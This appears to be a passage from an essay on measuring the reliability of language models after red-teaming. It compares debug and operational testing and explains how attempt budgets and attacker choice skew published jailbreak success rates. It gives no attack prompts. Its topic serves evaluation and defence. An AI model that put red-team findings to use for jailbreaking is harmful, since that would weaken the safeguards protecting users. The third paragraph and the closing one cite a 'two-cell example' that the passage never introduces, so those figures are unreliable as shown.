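Developers can repair the failures a red team finds, so a team might also judge its tests by how reliable the model is after the repairs. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compare two ways of testing ordinary software by this standard. In debug testing, the tester looks for bugs wherever they seem likely. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs as they would occur in use and watches for failures. In their mathematical models, either method can produce the more reliable program, depending on the case.

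Debug testing can find more failures than tests drawn from ordinary use and still reduce the failure rate less, because some failures almost never occur in use. Suppose a model has 20 obscure failures that each occur once in a million conversations, and a common one that occurs once in a thousand. A guided campaign that finds and repairs all 20 obscure failures lowers the failure rate from 1,020 per million conversations to 1,000. A run of 2,000 tests drawn from ordinary use has an 86 percent chance of finding the common failure, and repairing it lowers the rate to 20 per million.

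Guided testing does better in the two-cell example. The risky cell contributes 0.5 of the 0.59 points, so a team that found and fixed every failure there would remove 85 percent of the failures users encounter. The predictor therefore improves reliability most if it accounts for both how common a situation is and how often the model fails in it.

Frankl and colleagues measure a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures, not by how severe those failures are. They suggest applying their results separately to each level of severity, which would suit a red team well.

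They also doubt that anyone can count bugs objectively. Developers usually define a bug by the change that fixes it, and two developers might fix the same failures with different changes. Their analysis instead uses the set of inputs that stop failing after a given repair. Counts of "distinct" jailbreaks have the same weakness, since one broad repair may remove ten findings that a red team had listed separately.

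### Reading a published attack success rate

OpenAI's recent system cards describe where several sets of tests came from, including the difficult prompts and past ChatGPT conversations used for GPT-5.6 and the saved contest attacks used for GPT-6 Astra. Only the past conversations come close to measuring failures in use.

A failure rate measured on a benchmark applies only to queries that resemble the benchmark. OpenAI reported a violation rate of 0.0559 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking on internal safety benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues convert to over 500 failures per million queries. If OpenAI chose harder prompts than users typically write, the rate in use would be lower than that.

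The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of prompts does. In *Fair ASR* (2026), one attack method's average success rate rises from 40.4 percent with one call to the target to 92.4 percent with ten. Another method ranks eighth of eight with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. *MT-JailBench* (2026) finds that methods which attack over several turns vary widely in how much they depend on their search budget, and recommends that evaluators report and control that budget. A success rate alone also doesn't show how much work each attempt took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives the example of comparing an attack that takes 500 optimisation steps with one that rewrites the prompt once.

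A reader who knows the number of attempts can at least work out a range for how often the model fails. For GPT-6 Astra, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 percent. If the attempts are independent and every case is equally vulnerable, each attempt succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in 45 percent of cases. If attempts always succeed in 8.5 percent of cases and never succeed in the rest, the chance of success is 8.5 percent whether there is one attempt or 100. The true rates lie between these extremes, and knowing the success rate for a single attempt would narrow the range considerably.

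A different attacker could still do better. Jain and colleagues pooled three attacker models and found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best single model found. A low failure rate against one automated attacker is therefore weak evidence about what a determined group could do.

To estimate the failure rate in use from guided tests, a reader would need the number of tests and failures in each category, how the developer picked the prompts within it, and its share of use. The test results and the selection method would be useful even without the shares, because readers could supply their own. In the example with two cells, a company whose staff hold only risky conversations should expect a failure rate of 5 percent. It could not work that out from just the raw rate of 4.0 percent or the correctly weighted rate of 0.59 percent.
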